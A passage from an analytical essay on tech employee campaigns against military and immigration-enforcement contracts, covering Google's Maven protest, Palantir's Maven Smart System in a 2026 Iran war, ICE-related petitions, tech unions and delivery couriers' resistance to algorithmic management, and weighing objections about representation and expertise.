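The campaign therefore changed Google's conduct within about three months. Alex, the Google engineer who spoke to Tech Policy Press, remembers the principles as barring all military use, but the wording that Boag and colleagues quote leaves room for military work that doesn't directly facilitate injury. By Alex's account, Google dropped the restriction in early 2025. It had already taken on a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government and military. When employees held sit-ins against that contract in April 2024, Google fired 28 workers and then roughly 20 more. The fired workers call this retaliation.

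Any effect the campaign had on government is much harder to find. The Pentagon kept the program and expanded it with another vendor, Palantir. In May 2024 the company won a five-year contract to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). Less than two years later, the United States used the system in its war on Iran. Senior officials said that it identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). With its help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

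Google's departure may have delayed the program or raised its cost, but neither effect is easy to measure. The Pentagon could clearly replace a vendor whose staff objected. To stop the program, the employees would have needed every capable company to refuse, or elected officials to step in.

A refusal by the whole industry is possible. In December 2016, after Donald Trump's campaign raised the idea of a registry of Muslims, 2,843 tech workers pledged not to help build one. Facebook, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others then made similar commitments, and the administration never pursued the registry. Boag and colleagues count this as a success. But there was no contract to cancel or program to keep running, and the administration may have had other reasons to drop the idea.

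Government can also push back against a company that refuses. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic insisted on limits to the military use of its models. *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the government labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk and that President Trump told federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with it. Employees at Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic with a court brief. Executives who might give in to their staff now also have to consider the risk of a similar government response.

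Voters may have more influence over Palantir than Google's employees had. Trump has acknowledged that the war probably contributed to Republican losses in the November 2026 midterm elections. Two weeks after the vote, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described the company's focus on civilian protection as anticipating the challenge it faces in a divided Washington. So far Palantir has changed how it presents itself, but it may not have changed its software.

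### The wider record

Boag and colleagues looked beyond Maven, using a public archive of collective action in the tech industry drawn mostly from English-language news. They divided the 139 entries up to 2021 tagged "ethics" into 150 separate actions and sorted these by type. Nearly half, 73, were letters or petitions. Only 11 were protest strikes, and the archive contained no strike by a majority of a company's workers.

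Some early campaigns, especially in 2017 and 2018, won with public pressure from 1 to 3 percent of the workforce. Companies then learned that they could wait out bad press. In 2019 hundreds of employees at GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service for storing and sharing code, asked the company to cancel its contract with ICE. More than 700 outside developers backed them, but GitHub kept the contract.

This history is plausible, but the data can't prove it. The archive records single actions instead of whole campaigns, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes effectiveness hard to evaluate.

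Abdalla likewise holds that successes have become rarer, partly because of retaliation and tougher contracts. The study found 153 actions by Google and Microsoft workers reported in American newspapers up to March 2025, with a peak in the late 2010s. But it didn't measure whether the actions succeeded, so the decline in successes is a premise of the study, not a result. Even the fall in reported actions may partly reflect what editors chose to cover. Only 22 of the 153 actions concerned Palestine or war, while 43 concerned pay, benefits and other working conditions, so most of this record isn't about government contracts.

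The campaign against police use of facial recognition suggests that employee protest is more effective alongside a movement outside the company. In June 2018, 500 Amazon employees signed a letter asking the company to stop selling the technology to law enforcement. Amazon suspended police use two years later, after tens of millions of people had protested the murder of George Floyd and a day after IBM said it would leave the market. Boag and colleagues argue that years of research and organizing had made a suspension the "safe" choice by then. If they are right, the employees helped make possible a concession they couldn't have won alone. That would support Bloch-Wehba's view that movements have to work both inside and outside firms.

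Unions could give employees more lasting power than petitions do, but they are hard to build. For *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), Sum, Konvicka and colleagues interviewed 44 organizers from 28 American workplaces, most of them full-time employees of tech companies. Some had lost their jobs in layoffs or firings that they saw as retaliation. One union dissolved after the company offered every employee a buyout and most left. Others effectively ended when new owners bought their companies. Workers on H-1B visas, whose right to stay in the country depends on their employer, were wary of supporting a union in public. One organizer said the labor board's penalty against the company was trivial compared with its annual revenue.

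Organizers also reported gains, including higher pay, better health care and protection against intrusive monitoring. One organizer had met members of a nurses' union that had won algorithmic transparency in its contract. Such transparency is close to the control Bloch-Wehba wants workers to have, although it covers software used in the nurses' own workplace. The interviews are mostly about unionizing and provide little evidence about whether a union could stop a sale to the government. The interviewees were also committed enough to organize, so we can't use their accounts to judge how common the gains or the retaliation are.

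Workers who resist algorithmic management can end up strengthening the software. For *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) conducted 37 interviews with 17 current and former managers from ten food and grocery delivery platforms. The managers said that couriers repeatedly found gaps in the system, which the companies then closed. When couriers learned to reject orders until the fee rose, one platform capped the fee. Other couriers faked their GPS location to get more work, and companies responded with closer location checks that also applied to couriers who had followed the rules. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that couriers were in effect doing unpaid testing and debugging of the systems that controlled them.

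DeVrio et al. (2024) offer the more general explanation that people who protect themselves within a harmful system may get relief quickly but leave its underlying logic in place.

Strikes worked differently from these individual tactics. One manager said that no automated system could fix a strike, and that the company had to find out why couriers had stopped working. Some platforms negotiated, but they had also prepared for strikes, for example with software that removes restaurants from the app when there are too few couriers. Another manager put the loss from a strike just before Valentine's Day at "13k," which was "peanuts" to the business. These accounts come from managers, who may overstate how well they cope. Some of the individual tactics were also fraud, such as marking an undelivered meal as delivered, which customers would want the company to stop. The study is strong evidence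 that individual evasion has limits, but it is little evidence about a campaign to cancel a public contract.

### Immigration enforcement in 2026

The employee campaigns of 2026 tested recent tactics on government contracts. Early in the year, after federal agents had killed Keith Porter, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, 1,500 Google workers signed a petition about the company's work for ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Tech Policy Press describes the petition as a demand to cut the contracts, but the four demands that Alex listed are milder. They ask Google to acknowledge the danger workers face, hold a question-and-answer session, protect everyone who works there, including cafeteria staff, and disclose its ties to the agencies and limit the use of its products for state violence.

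By mid-March 2026 the campaign had won none of this. Alex said that Google's leadership had not responded to the petition, and that the last answer employees got about government contracts mentioned the company's work with NASA. More than a thousand employees signed a petition over CBP in 2019, but that didn't get any contracts canceled either. The organizers, who take the Maven campaign as their model, are still recruiting at tables in the company's cafes.

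ICE has continued to award surveillance contracts. In September 2026, it awarded a disputed one to Thomson Reuters, according to Wilkinson's *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (2026).

Some outside campaigns have reported quicker results, though against companies that provide buildings and loans instead of software. In *It's ICE or us* (2026), the campaigner Laura Berlin writes that residents of Minnesota's Twin Cities flooded a property developer with calls one January morning because it planned to lease a warehouse to ICE. By 11:30 its chief executive had told a state legislator that the deal was dead. Protesters also targeted Citizens Bank over its loans to detention companies, and Jersey City withdrew $265 million from the bank.

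Berlin is an advocate describing her own side's victories, and two cases she chose don't establish a pattern. But she usefully points out that many of ICE's suppliers also sell to cities and states, where residents have more influence than they do in Washington. A city that moves its money also acts through elected officials, unlike a group of employees.

### Whom the campaigners speak for

Even a campaign that works may not have the right to decide for everyone else. About 5 percent of Google employees signed the Maven letter, judging by the size of the workforce that year. The 1,500 who signed in 2026 are equal to about 1 percent of the company's 2021 workforce. Nobody elected the signers, and Abdalla notes that American tech workers lean Democratic, so their objections may differ from the public's.

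They may not represent other tech workers well either. In the archive that Boag and colleagues used, about half of the entries on white-collar workers were tagged "ethics", compared with about 9 percent of those on blue-collar workers. Warehouse workers and drivers may care just as much about what their companies sell, but they have more urgent problems with pay and safety, and less protection if they speak up. If the law gave workers a larger role without covering contractors and warehouse staff, that role could go mainly to engineers.

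Bloch-Wehba can reply that the existing process doesn't represent the public either. It favors firms and elite institutions, and voters can't judge a system that trade secrecy hides from them. Elections also leave out many of the people most affected, since Iranians can't vote on how the Pentagon chooses targets and immigrants who aren't citizens can't vote on ICE.

This reply succeeds against anyone who treats an ordinary government contract as the will of the people, but it doesn't show that employees would represent the excluded any better. The strength of the objection depends largely on what employees ask for. An engineer who declines to work on a weapon needs no mandate, because she is deciding only about her own labor. A demand for disclosure is also easy to defend, since disclosure lets more people judge the contract. The objection is strongest when a small group of employees tries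 to stop a program that an informed legislature has approved.

### Expertise and performance

Another objection is that choosing and testing these systems takes technical knowledge that most people lack. Cotter argues that what ordinary people know about online platforms' algorithms should count alongside expert knowledge. The delivery platforms offer some support for this. Their managers had the data and the engineers, yet they often learned only by luck that couriers were exploiting a flaw, and one manager said such problems were hard to see within a week or two. In West Virginia, families knew that a relative's needs had not changed when the home-care budget fell.

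People who live with a system can notice failures that its designers miss, but they may not know what caused a failure or whether a repair would hurt someone else. Cotter recognizes a tension between participation and expertise, but that doesn't settle who should prevail when affected people and experts disagree. Her argument justifies giving affected people a part in oversight, but not letting them decide technical questions by vote.

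Tech workers complicate the division between experts and the public because many of them are experts. Boag and colleagues recall that in 1986 dozens of leading computer scientists opposed President Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defense program, arguing that nobody could reliably build and test its software. Employees who make this kind of argument use technical authority, much as the technocratic approach does, but to oppose a project instead of supporting it.

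In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai argue that critics should compare a digital system with the human decisions it would replace, rather than with a perfect system. Officials get tired, forget things and hold prejudices, and groups of them can talk themselves into bad decisions. A well-chosen algorithm may be more accurate and consistent, so a movement that blocks it could leave people worse off. Coglianese and Lai want officials to decide case by case and adopt a system only if it would improve on current practice.

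Maven shows why that condition matters. Advocates have claimed that AI makes targeting more precise and spares civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early use of the program in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after its introduction, with no evidence that the AI had reduced it. Other parts of the campaign may have changed at the same time, so the rise doesn't prove that the software caused the increase, but it is a reason not to assume that the software was an improvement.

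Bloch-Wehba's point about secrecy is a stronger reply here than it was on representation. Outsiders can't make the comparison Coglianese and Lai want, between a vendor's system and human officials, if they can't see the system's error rates or test results, so that comparison depends on some of the disclosure that movements demand. But if the results were public and the system clearly did better than the officials, opponents would need an objection that didn't rest on its mistakes.

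In Maven's case, they could question what the system is for. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI tools used in Iran had largely worked as programmed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said the tools serve mainly to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible and don't address whether more and faster strikes lead to victory. Engineers can measure how well the software finds targets, but they have no special authority over whether the country should strike so many.
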